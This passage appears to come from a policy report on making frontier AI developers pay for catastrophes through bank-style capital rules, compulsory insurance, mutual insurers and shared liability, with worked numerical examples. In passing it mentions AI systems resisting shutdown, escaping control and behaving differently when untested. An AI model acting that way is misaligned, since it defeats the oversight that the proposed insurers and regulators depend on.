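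The United States has been slower to change. A March 2026 proposal would replace the country's model-based methods, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). The Federal Reserve expects to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

Banks record thousands of operational losses and share the data with one another. If regulators still could not rely on banks' models, they have less reason to trust an AI developer's own model of a catastrophe that has never happened.

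### The current formula

The formula starts from the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size based mainly on its income from interest, fees and trading, averaged over three years. It works like income tax bands, with a rate of 12% on the first €1 billion, 15% on the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% on anything above that. For a bank with a business indicator of €40 billion, the calculation is

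(€1bn × 12%) + (€29bn × 15%) + (€10bn × 18%) = €0.12bn + €4.35bn + €1.80bn = €6.27bn.

Regulators add this €6.27 billion to the capital the bank needs for bad loans and trading losses. They multiply it by 12.5, which gives €78.4 billion of "risk-weighted assets", and apply the bank's required capital ratio to the total. At the basic ratio of 8%, the bank again needs €6.27 billion for operational losses. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that US regulators chose the same factor for this reason. Most large banks must meet a higher ratio. At 12%, this bank would need €9.4 billion.

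### Counting past losses

The standard then adjusts the €6.27 billion for the bank's own record. It takes the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years and multiplies them by 15. If L is the result and B is the amount from the formula above, the multiplier is

ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8),

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The multiplier is exactly 1 when L equals B.

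| Average yearly losses | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €3.4 billion |
| €209 million | 0.83 | €5.2 billion |
| €418 million | 1.00 | €6.3 billion |
| €836 million | 1.24 | €7.8 billion |

The adjustment gives a bank a modest extra reason to avoid losses. Suppose the bank with average losses of €418 million pays €1 billion to settle a lawsuit. Its ten-year average rises by €100 million, and it needs about €420 million more capital until the settlement drops out of the record. If capital costs the bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the extra capital adds about €210 million in costs over ten years, or a fifth of the settlement.

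The Basel Committee lets a country set the multiplier to 1 for all its banks. A careful bank and a careless one of the same size then need almost exactly the same capital. (Losses can still count as an operating expense in the business indicator, but in this example the €1 billion settlement would add at most €60 million to the requirement, for three years.)

Australia ignores past losses when setting a bank's capital requirement, while Canada counts them, according to ORX, an association through which banks share data on operational losses. South Africa also counts them, according to BLSA's *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025). The European Union has switched off the adjustment for past losses, and the United Kingdom plans to do the same when its version of the rules takes effect in January 2027. A US proposal in 2023 would have let past losses raise a bank's requirement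 but never lower it. The formula in the 2026 proposal, as described by Holland & Knight (2026), omits past losses, although banks would still have to collect and report the data, according to Moore & Van Allen.

There is a reasonable case for leaving past losses out of the calculation. If they counted, a bank that had dismissed the managers responsible for a scandal and fixed the fault would still need extra capital for years, while a bank that had just cut its compliance staff would have a lower requirement until something went wrong.

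A uniform capital requirement also leaves banks with a better incentive to be careful than Michigan's fuel tank owners had when they paid a flat fee into a state fund. The fund paid for a careless owner's leak, but a careless bank's shareholders lose their own money first. However, the requirement gives shareholders no reward for care before a loss occurs.

### The formula applied to AI

No regulator applies this formula to AI developers, so the following figures are only an illustration, with annualised revenue as the business indicator and the euro thresholds read as dollars. Based on revenue in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI (about $40 billion annualised) would need $6.3 billion of capital and Anthropic (about $67 billion) would need $11.2 billion.

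Both amounts are well below the $20 billion in Trout's test of what developers could pay. The rates come from banks' experience, and there is no reason to expect the damage from an AI catastrophe to be a similar share of revenue.

Counting past losses would make the result worse. If Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement were its only operational loss in five years, the shortest record the Basel standard normally accepts, and its insurers had paid none of it, the multiplier for past losses would still be below 1 and the requirement would fall to about $8.8 billion. A developer with no losses would get a 46% discount, although years without an accident are weak evidence of safety.

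### What victims would receive

A higher capital requirement would give a developer's owners more to lose. Whether it would also help victims depends on how the developer had used the money and who else had a claim to it.

Suppose a developer has $60 billion of assets: $20 billion in cash, $25 billion of computing equipment, and models and other intangible assets that its accounts value at $15 billion. It owes $15 billion to lenders who can seize the equipment and $5 billion to suppliers, so its capital is $40 billion. (Bank regulators generally refuse to count intangible assets, and on that basis it would have only $25 billion.)

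An accident then causes $100 billion of harm. The models become worthless, and the lenders take the $15 billion from the sale of the equipment. Suppliers claim $20 billion for cancelled contracts, and the victims get $16 billion as their proportionate share of the cash.

The table compares this with three other arrangements, ignoring legal costs. The last column assumes that the developer had spent any unrestricted cash on training a new model before the accident.

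| Arrangement | Victims receive | If the developer had spent its free cash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | $16 billion | Nothing |
| Victims rank ahead of suppliers | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Victims rank ahead of suppliers and secured lenders | $35 billion | $15 billion |
| The $20 billion in cash is in a trust for victims | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Spending the cash would also have reduced the developer's capital to $20 billion, and a regulator could have ordered it to raise more. But the regulator would have had to act quickly, because at the rate of OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, a developer would use up $40 billion of capital in about nine months. If the developer could not find new investors, the regulator would have to choose, as Wyoming did with Alpha Natural Resources, between shutting the company down and letting it carry on without the required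 security.

Ranking victims' claims ahead of all other creditors' costs the developer nothing until it borrows. Lenders would then charge more or refuse to lend, because victims' claims after an accident could use up their collateral. Texas accepted that drawback when it ranked its own claims on insolvent oil operators ahead of secured debt. Lenders who ranked behind victims would at least have a reason to ask how the developer guards against accidents.

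A trust protects victims' compensation from the developer's spending and its other creditors, provided that an independent trustee controls the money and invests it in something like government bonds. The developer's own shares would be useless because their price would collapse after an accident. But like a mining company's cash deposit, a trust ties up money that the developer could otherwise use.

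### Proposals for AI developers

The fullest proposal for a capital rule is in *Fostering the Common Good* (Voeneky and Schmidt, 2022). It would require a company to pay "regulatory capital" into a fund before putting a high-risk AI product on the market. A commission of independent experts would set the amount and review it regularly, perhaps every year. The payment would cover only harm from the company's own products, and the company would owe any damages above that amount. If the product caused no harm, the company would get the money back after about five to ten years.

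Their formula for the payment is

(g/c) × P × S,

where P is the chance that losses bankrupt the company and S is the average loss left unpaid when they do. The ratio g/c compares the cost to society of a dollar of unpaid loss with the value to the company of a dollar of its own money.

The developer in the earlier worked example has $20 billion and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident. The accident would leave $80 billion unpaid, so if g equals c, the developer's payment for the year is $800 million. The $300 million precaution halves the risk, which saves the developer $400 million on the payment and $100 million in its own expected losses, so it takes the precaution.

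This works only if the developer gives up the money permanently. If it expects a refund, the $800 million payment costs it only what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 3 percentage points a year, that is $24 million, and the precaution would save half of it. The developer's total saving would be about $112 million, too little to justify spending $300 million on the precaution. The payment is also far too small to compensate victims, since it would cover only 1% of the $80 billion shortfall. A refundable deposit would have to be many times larger to justify the precaution or cover the shortfall.

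The experts would probably disagree about P and S. Voeneky and Schmidt suggest averaging their answers and giving more weight to experts whose past estimates were more accurate. If one expert recommended $1 billion and another $5 billion, and the second expert's estimates had four times the variance, the payment would be $1.8 billion. This method is sensible for products that fail often enough to test the experts' estimates, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

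Voeneky and Schmidt would not require any payment during research and development, so no money would be set aside for harm from a model stolen before its release. They prefer capital to compulsory insurance partly because insurers may refuse to cover a new technology for which there is little data.

The former trader Peter Chatwell also wants developers to hold reserves. He argues that reserves would work better than fines, because developers would be unlikely to set money aside for fines in advance. As an illustration, he suggests a reserve of 1% to 3% of the revenue from a narrow system whose outputs can be formally verified, and 20% to 35% or more for a powerful, autonomous model that nobody can verify. If all of Anthropic's revenue came from such models, a 35% reserve would be about $24 billion, roughly twice what the bank formula gives. Unlike the bank formula, this scale would let a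 developer hold a smaller reserve if it made its models easier to check.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from bank regulation to propose "buffers" of extra testing, outside audits and limits on how a developer uses a model internally. The size of the buffer would depend partly on training compute, multiplied by scores between 0 and 1 for how autonomously the model acts and how many systems and users it can affect. These measures could prevent harm that no payment would undo, but developers would not have to set aside money to compensate victims.

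Legislative drafters have so far worked out strict liability in more detail than capital requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including any that cause at least $1 billion of property damage. The summary's list of key provisions does not include a duty to hold capital, post a bond or buy insurance.

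## Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

Weil would require every frontier developer to buy liability insurance, and would rely on the insurers to check how safe the developers are. Under several recent proposals, licensed private auditors called independent verification organizations would do this checking instead, and the developer would typically choose and pay them. Weil compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for issuers' business and so had a reason to rate generously.

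### Insurers as safety inspectors

An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it loses money if it approves a dangerous developer. Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. Fire insurers backed it from 1894 because they were paying for fires caused by electricity. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which works because the people at risk from a faulty appliance are usually its buyers.

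Under Weil's proposal, the government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances and make sure insurers could pay claims. Insurers would hire specialists, write safety rules into their policies and make continued cover depend on the developer fixing any faults the insurers found. The government would therefore not have to judge which models are safe.

Each policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole business, not a particular model. Weil points to workers' compensation insurance, in which an employer pays a premium based on its estimated payroll and settles the difference at the end of the year. Some changes would make the insurer reassess the developer sooner:

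- a new frontier training run;
- the publication of a model's weights, when customers could previously use the model only through the developer's own service; and
- capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

The insurer would have to reassess the risk before the developer published any model weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. The law would also need to settle which year's policy pays if someone steals a model in one year and criminals use it in another.

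Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the largest catastrophes, because an insurer that cannot pay for one is judgment-proof too. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government keep direct oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares a badly designed insurance requirement with a better one.

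| Design choice | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that deploy their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harm covered | A wide range, including many small product accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Required cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for infrastructure failure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for systemic harm from AI agents |
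| Who may sell the cover | Any insurer, including the developer's own captive | Only insurers with a strong financial rating, and no pure captives |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little because insurers would exclude catastrophes, sell small policies and wait to learn from claims which customers were dangerous. The required amount might not make the largest startups buy more cover. OpenAI reportedly already has about $300 million of cover, according to Allen.

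The narrow mandate names the catastrophes to be covered because insurers would otherwise exclude them. It requires a large amount of coverage because, according to people in the industry, insurers give much more attention to policies above about $100 million. It applies to only a few developers because an insurer can study five customers closely but not five thousand. An insurer that might have to pay $2 billion for an unprecedented disaster has no past claims to learn from, so it has to work out in advance how the disaster could happen.

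A list of named catastrophes will miss any that nobody thought of. Trout would require insurers to search regularly for new threats, but someone would still have to add them to the list.

Trout also suggests that a cap on developers' liability would lower premiums. A cap above the policy limit would have little effect on premiums, because the insurer never pays more than the policy limit. Such a cap would help mainly if insurers feared, as the tanker owners' clubs did in 1994, that courts would make them pay more than they had agreed to.

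### Captives and weak insurers

Alphabet and Microsoft already own captives, which are insurers that cover their parent companies. Trout expects that if captives satisfied an insurance mandate, the richest developers would insure themselves and no outsider would check their precautions, while smaller rivals would pay market rates.

Without the minimum financial rating, developers would have a reason to choose the insurer least able to pay, because it could charge less. Suppose a policy covers $2 billion and the chance of a full claim is 1% a year. An insurer able to pay in full would expect to pay $20 million a year in claims. An insurer with $200 million of capital can lose only that amount, so its expected loss is $2 million a year and it can offer a much lower price.

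A developer with $200 billion does not need an insurer to help it pay a $2 billion claim, so ability to pay cannot justify Trout's ban on captives. Besides the race for a market, Trout points out that rivals benefit from any safety research a developer publishes, so each developer has a reason to do too little of it. One developer's disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation. The company most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. An outside insurer has no stake in winning the race, and if it covers several developers, it gains from research that makes all of them safer.

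Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that helps insurers price AI risk and would probably gain from a mandate. Trout finished the research before joining, and the company did not pay for it.

### Price and supply

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. These figures are rough because they come from conversations, not from policies sold.

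At those prices an insurer would break even, ignoring its expenses, if it paid out the whole limit once every 10 to 17 years. American Nuclear Insurers charges about 0.22% of the limit, which implies a full payout about once every 450 years. Insurers may think frontier AI is that much more dangerous, or they may be charging extra because they are unsure of the risk. Weil welcomes a surcharge for uncertainty, because a developer could reduce it by making its systems easier to evaluate.

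The narrow mandate requires at least four times as much cover as Trout thinks the market will supply. On its own, it could therefore stop frontier development, which Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory". Trout's preferred remedy is a mutual insurer owned by the developers. If they fail to form one, the government would create a joint underwriting association, a pool that sells insurance unavailable on the ordinary market.

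Regulators can require insurers to join such a pool if they want to sell other policies. Members usually share the premiums and losses in proportion to their ordinary business. If the pool paid a $2 billion claim, an insurer with a 2% share would lose $40 million. That is similar to the maximum coverage specialist AI insurers now offer a single customer, which Allen puts at $25 million to $50 million. The whole claim would be about 0.2% of American property and casualty insurers' surplus, so insurers' willingness to take the risk is what limits supply at this level.

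A compulsory pool has two drawbacks. If it charges too little, its members will try to recover their losses by raising premiums for drivers and homeowners. And if it has to accept every developer, it cannot threaten to refuse cover, which is an insurer's strongest way to change a customer's behavior. To preserve that threat, the law would have to let the pool withhold cover until a developer met the pool's safety conditions.

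### What $2 billion of cover would change

In the earlier example, a developer had $20 billion, no insurance and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident. It declined a $300 million precaution that would have halved that chance, because the precaution would have saved it only $100 million a year.

Suppose the developer buys $2 billion of fairly priced cover from an insurer that can observe the precaution. Taking the precaution would cut the premium from $20 million to $10 million, and the developer's total saving would be only about $110 million. If the insurer charged six times its expected claims, as a 6% price would imply here, and kept to that multiple, the saving would be about $160 million. Either way, the developer would still decline the precaution. At a fair price, it would need about twenty times as much cover before it accepted.

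The insurer could instead make the precaution a condition of cover, but it has little reason to, because the precaution would cost its customer $300 million and save the insurer only $10 million a year in expected claims. It would insist on cheaper measures, such as better control over who can copy a model's weights.

Weil answers that cheap measures also help against the worst disasters. Protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what agents do would prevent many small losses and some enormous ones. The argument is strong for those measures but weaker for precautions that matter only in a catastrophe, such as research into whether a model would resist being shut down.

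Required cover could start lower and rise in tiers. Trout suggests linking it to how much risky work a developer does, and Weil's minimum would vary with circumstances, but neither gives a schedule. The tiers below are only an illustration, and the last column assumes that Trout's price range holds for larger sums.

| Developer | Required cover | Yearly premium at 6% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Models well behind the frontier | $100 million | $6 million to $10 million |
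| Frontier models with limited access | $500 million | $30 million to $50 million |
| Frontier models in wide use | $2 billion | $120 million to $200 million |
| Models that pass tests for dangerous capabilities | $20 billion | $1.2 billion to $2 billion |

The events that Weil says should prompt a new assessment could also move a developer up a tier, and an outside body could run any tests. The highest tiers could take effect later, once someone was willing to sell the cover. A legislature would do better to fix the dates of the increases in advance than to wait for insurers to offer more, because the cover insurers offered American reactors did not grow in real terms for sixty years.

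### The cyber insurance record

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. Insurers have sold cyber insurance for more than two decades, but Schwarcz and Wolff think they have done little to make customers safer.

Cyber insurers lacked data because most victims did not have to report attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. Past claims were also a poor guide to future ones. Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as hard to track. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

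In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout replies that every new risk lacks a claims history, and that AI systems are much cheaper to test than reactors. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' figure was about right. But a reactor's design, unlike an AI system's, stays much the same for decades. Trout's survey of past catastrophes also found that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, but badly before then. For example, they had not priced in an attack like that of September 11, 2001, and many withdrew terrorism cover after it.

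Schwarcz and Wolff's second objection is that competition makes insurers less thorough. Many still assess customers with long questionnaires, because a more intrusive inspection might drive the customer to a rival. Insurers learn little from the answers about how well a company has set up its defences, so they base premiums mostly on its revenue and industry. A company that spends more on security may then save nothing on its premium.

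Trout answers that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A premium based on size can also discourage a developer from doing too much risky work, as Shavell's point about charging by the mile implies. This works less well if the insurer measures size by revenue, since a developer can run dangerous experiments before it has anything to sell.

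In 2022 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz pointed out that competition also leads insurers to invest too little in prevention. If an insurer pays to find out how a customer can become safer, a rival may then offer the safer customer a lower price. Trout's mandate would avoid this because the mutual or pool would probably have no competitors. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance, which found that monopoly insurers invested more in prevention, and notes that even the sceptics think specialist insurers can reduce losses.

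Insurers may also not know which precautions to require. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers often lack good evidence about which security measures work best, partly because the lawyers who oversee investigations do not want the details recorded. There is even less agreement about how to make AI safe. Trout proposes that insurers require a sound general standard and test systems often. This would catch careless developers but would not show how to prevent a failure that nobody understands.

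An insurer loses money only if its customer has to pay, so legal defense may save it more than safety engineering. Some cyber insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings even with the attacked company. This made the company harder to sue but also kept it from learning what had gone wrong.

Trout accepts this point and thinks only a change in the law can fix the problem. If developers were strictly liable, hiding evidence of carelessness would protect them less, because victims would not have to prove carelessness. Trout's example is workers' compensation, which made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. American injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, but machines and working practices also changed, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline.

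The liability rule matters even more if there is only one insurer. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. A monopoly insurer could therefore reduce claims by keeping the whole industry's standards low, and might oppose safety research that would raise those standards. Trout's case for a single insurer is much weaker without strict liability.

### What an insurer could observe

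In Shavell's model, the case for compulsory insurance is strongest when the insurer can observe how much care its customer takes. Trout and colleagues propose that AI insurers use test results in place of the claims history they lack. They also recommend that insurers consider outside audits of developers, share records of incidents and require a technical investigation before settling a major claim.

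| Evidence | What the insurer could learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model | What the model can do, and how often attacks get past its safeguards | How many criminals will try, how much damage they will do, and how the model behaves when nobody is testing it |
| Audits of the developer | Whether the controls it describes exist | What its managers do under pressure after the auditors leave |
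| Incident reports | Which failures came close to causing harm | Failures that nobody notices or reports |
| Continuous monitoring | Changes in how the developer and its customers use the model | Anything done with stolen or published copies |

Expected claims fall by a smaller proportion than test results improve. Suppose a repair cuts the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards from 2% to 1%. If a criminal can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 87% to 63%, so an insurer that halved the premium would be giving too large a discount.

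Insurers could also learn more after an accident. If they refused to pay because a developer had been careless, victims would go uncompensated. A law could instead make the insurer pay the victims, as tanker guarantors must, and then let it recover the money from a developer that had broken the policy's safety conditions. This would deter a rich developer but do little to deter one that an accident would bankrupt.

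### Barriers to entry and the role of regulators

Startups could not afford the narrow mandate's premium of $120 million to $200 million, which is more than Cohere or Mistral had in revenue when Trout examined them. Trout would exempt such companies by applying the mandate only to the few developers at the frontier, but any company that tried to join them would have to pay the premium, perhaps before it had sold anything.

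Weil replies that if a developer cannot afford the premium, it should change what it is doing. That is right if the premium matches the expected harm. Suppose that each year a careful startup has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion accident and would earn $50 million before damages. Its expected harm is $20 million, so its work is worth doing, but a premium of 6% of the $2 billion would cost $120 million and shut it down. A surcharge for uncertainty falls hardest on new companies, which have had the least time to prove that they are safe.

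Compulsory insurance could also cost victims more than it appears to. Geistfeld points out that liability insurance often pays for injuries that victims' own policies, such as health insurance, already cover, and that customers pay for the duplication through higher prices. This objection is stronger against the broad mandate than the narrow one, because ordinary policies often exclude the kinds of catastrophe on Trout's list.

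Governments may also regulate less if they expect insurers to do it for them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the United States could have required companies to report cyber attacks twenty years earlier if officials had not assumed that insurers would collect the data. They therefore prefer laws like California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. However, the Act limits the penalty to $1 million, even for a disaster that kills more than 50 people.

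Trout agrees that the danger is real but notes that insurers sometimes push for regulation, as American car insurers did when they lobbied for compulsory airbags. A reporting law would also support an insurance requirement by giving insurers the data they lack. It would be a mistake to delay such a law in the hope that an insurance requirement would make it unnecessary.

### The law in late 2026

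In October 2020 the European Parliament called for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. It proposed capping damages at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm, limits better suited to harm from a faulty robot than to a catastrophe. The European Commission's 2022 draft AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, but it left compulsory insurance for a later review. The Commission has since withdrawn the draft, and according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the Parliament did not challenge the withdrawal.

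The most advanced American proposals rely on inspection. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations. Weil says the act would need an amendment to link this requirement to insurance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version of the act with two rival bills and mentions no duty to insure in any of them. The table adds two liability bills whose published summaries also mention no such duty.

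| Text | Main approach | Duty to insure |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution (2020) | Strict liability for high-risk AI, with a cap | Yes, but it never became law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private verifiers, no binding federal safety standards | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers, and government approval before a model's release | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | None reported |
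| AI LEAD Act | Product liability for developers and some deployers | None reported |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Easier lawsuits by third parties against developers | None reported |

The proposed AI LEAD Act would let a business sued over a developer's model ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would give businesses a reason to buy from developers that can pay damages. But if a developer became insolvent, some businesses would have to compensate victims themselves, and a small business may be no better able to pay than the developer.

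States have also concentrated on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as focused on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Connecticut is testing private verification. A certificate would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability.

The Trump administration has supported liability as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might not be strong enough, and courts have not settled whether the developer or the user is responsible when a model causes harm. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers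 until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Insurance cannot make up for weak liability law, because a liability policy pays only what its holder legally owes. The Institute for Law & AI made the same point in its 2025 comments on California's draft AI policy report. If a court decided that a user alone was responsible for an attack, the developer's insurer would owe the victims nothing, even under a $2 billion policy.

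## A mutual insurer and shared liability for frontier developers

Even a developer that is clearly liable might be unable to buy enough insurance on the ordinary market to cover the damages. Two proposals would make developers share liability for one another's harms. Under one, they would jointly own an insurer and pay it premiums in advance. Under the other, the law would require the rest of the industry to contribute after one developer caused more harm than it could pay for.

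### The proposed mutual

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which provides the kind of safety standards and risk assessments a mutual would need and so could gain business if developers formed one.

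Trout and colleagues describe such a mutual as a non-profit group captive, a captive with several owners. Trout's ban on captives applies only to those with a single owner. The mutual would cover catastrophes such as a biological attack, the collapse of critical infrastructure or the loss of control over an AI system. Traditional insurers would contribute expertise, but Trout and colleagues do not expect them to supply most of the money.

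In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 as a precedent for a mutual insurer for frontier developers. The city's wooden houses stood so close together that one owner's carelessness could burn down the neighbours' homes, and the mutual encouraged people to build in brick.

Members of a mutual can vote for its board, which Trout sees as the closest practical substitute for letting rivals vote on each other's behavior. This could help when each developer decides alone whether a model is safe to release. Suppose five developers could each release a similar dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. If a release needed the approval of three of the five, the chance would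 be about 0.9%. The benefit would be much smaller if the developers shared blind spots. A mutual could not forbid a release, but it could refuse to insure a member that went ahead.

Incident reviews are meant to uncover what lawsuits often leave hidden. Trout, Kvist and Dattani complain that most cases end in lawyer-drafted settlements, with no expert investigation. They recommend that AI insurers reconstruct what a system was told and what it did, then examine the decisions behind the failure, such as whether managers ignored warnings from tests. Each member would have a financial reason to learn from the findings, because another accident of the same kind would cost the mutual money.

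Developers would have several reasons to let the mutual inspect them. If the law required cover and barred single-owner captives, they might have nowhere else to buy it. A mutual also returns surplus premiums to its members, and each member would know that the same inspectors were checking its rivals. Trout cites broad agreement among scholars that mutuals prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers.

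The inspectors might still learn trade secrets. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do, but AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas many American electric utilities sold power in separate regions. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that large law firms own mutuals together although they are rivals. That supports the idea that competitors can share an insurer, but a law firm's insurer doesn't need information as sensitive as how a developer trains its most valuable product. Permanent staff who could not go back to work for a member would be safer than borrowed engineers, though they would lose touch with the technology sooner.

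### Shared residual liability

Friedman, then a law student, proposed letting developers decide whether to form a mutual. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would owe the rest. He modeled this on American state guaranty funds, which pay an insolvent insurer's customers with money from surviving insurers.

Under the simplest trigger, exhaustion, the other developers owe nothing until the responsible developer has paid all it can. Friedman worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its staff and technology. The other developers' liability could instead begin once the responsible developer has paid a fixed sum or a percentage of what it could pay, or when a public authority decides it should.

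Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests a formula based on its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI, and compares this to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charges banks for deposit insurance. But the FDIC charges banks before any of them fails, and it can draw on examiners' ratings of each bank. Friedman's inputs mostly measure size, so a developer would owe less if it trained a smaller model, but not if it guarded the same model better.

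A developer's own insurance could pay before its rivals became liable. A $2 billion policy, for example, would raise the threshold for the rivals' liability by $2 billion. Friedman accepts that the scheme, like insurance, depends on courts finding developers liable.

### One accident and five developers

Suppose developer A has $20 billion and a 1% yearly chance of causing $60 billion of harm. Rivals B, C, D and E would owe the remaining $40 billion. A precaution costing $190 million a year would halve that chance and lower expected harm by $300 million. But A's own expected losses would fall by only $100 million, so it would not pay for the precaution without help.

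The table compares three ways to divide the $40 billion. In the second, B has half of the four rivals' AI revenue, C a quarter, D three-sixteenths and E a sixteenth. In the third, a regulator that can measure danger directly assigns B 10% of the rivals' combined risk, C 20%, D 40% and E 30%. The amounts in brackets are what each rival would save per year if A took the precaution, assuming the rival could pay its share.

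| Rival | Equal shares | Shares by AI revenue | Shares by riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the largest and safest | $10 billion ($50 million) | $20 billion ($100 million) | $4 billion ($20 million) |
| C | $10 billion ($50 million) | $10 billion ($50 million) | $8 billion ($40 million) |
| D | $10 billion ($50 million) | $7.5 billion ($37.5 million) | $16 billion ($80 million) |
| E | $10 billion ($50 million) | $2.5 billion ($12.5 million) | $12 billion ($60 million) |

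Under every rule, the rivals together save $200 million a year, more than enough to cover A's $90 million shortfall. With shares based on revenue, B would gain by paying the whole $90 million itself. Under the other two rules, no single rival would gain by doing so, so at least two would have to agree to split the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay. A might also hold out for more, since being careless lets it charge its rivals for becoming more careful.

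Sharing liability in proportion to riskiness rewards each of A's rivals for its own care. If D halved its risk score, its share would fall from $16 billion to $10 billion, saving it an expected $60 million a year at a 1% annual chance of an accident. But this rule also gives B, the safest developer, the least reason to watch A, and gives the most reason to D and E, which have the worst safety records.

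A mutual could change A's behavior more directly. Suppose it covered the $40 billion above A's own $20 billion at a fair price, and could observe whether A took the precaution. Taking it would cut A's premium from $400 million to $200 million and its own expected losses by $100 million. A would save $300 million in total, so it would take the precaution without a payment from anyone. Under shared residual liability, A's rivals would pay the remaining losses and would have to find a way to influence A themselves.

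However, the mutual would struggle to hold enough money. If all five developers posed the same risk and each paid $400 million a year, it would collect $2 billion a year. It would need twenty years of premiums to cover one accident, and there is only a 37% chance that none of the five would have one in that time. To cover an accident from the start, it would need $8 billion from each member. Trout's suggested minimum of $2 billion in cover would require only $400 million from each, but it would pay for only a thirtieth of the harm in this example.

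### Whether rivals would really watch each other

Trout doubts that shared liability would be enough by itself. Before Three Mile Island, American reactor owners owed retrospective premiums for one another's accidents, but they set up their inspection body and mutual insurer only after it. This is weak evidence against Friedman's plan, because owners then risked only $5 million per reactor, while the rivals in the example risk billions.

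A larger share of the liability would give A's rivals a motive to watch it, but no right to enter its offices or test its models. Friedman expects developers to negotiate agreements on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools that keep AI systems under control, but A could refuse to join. A mutual could require access for inspectors as a condition of cover, which is a strong reason to combine it with shared liability. Friedman suggests that rivals might form a mutual to insure against their new liability, with more cover for members that adopt stricter safety practices.

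Peer pressure within an industry can depend heavily on a regulator. Trout recounts that the nuclear industry's inspectors got one plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut the plant. No American agency has comparable power over a frontier developer.

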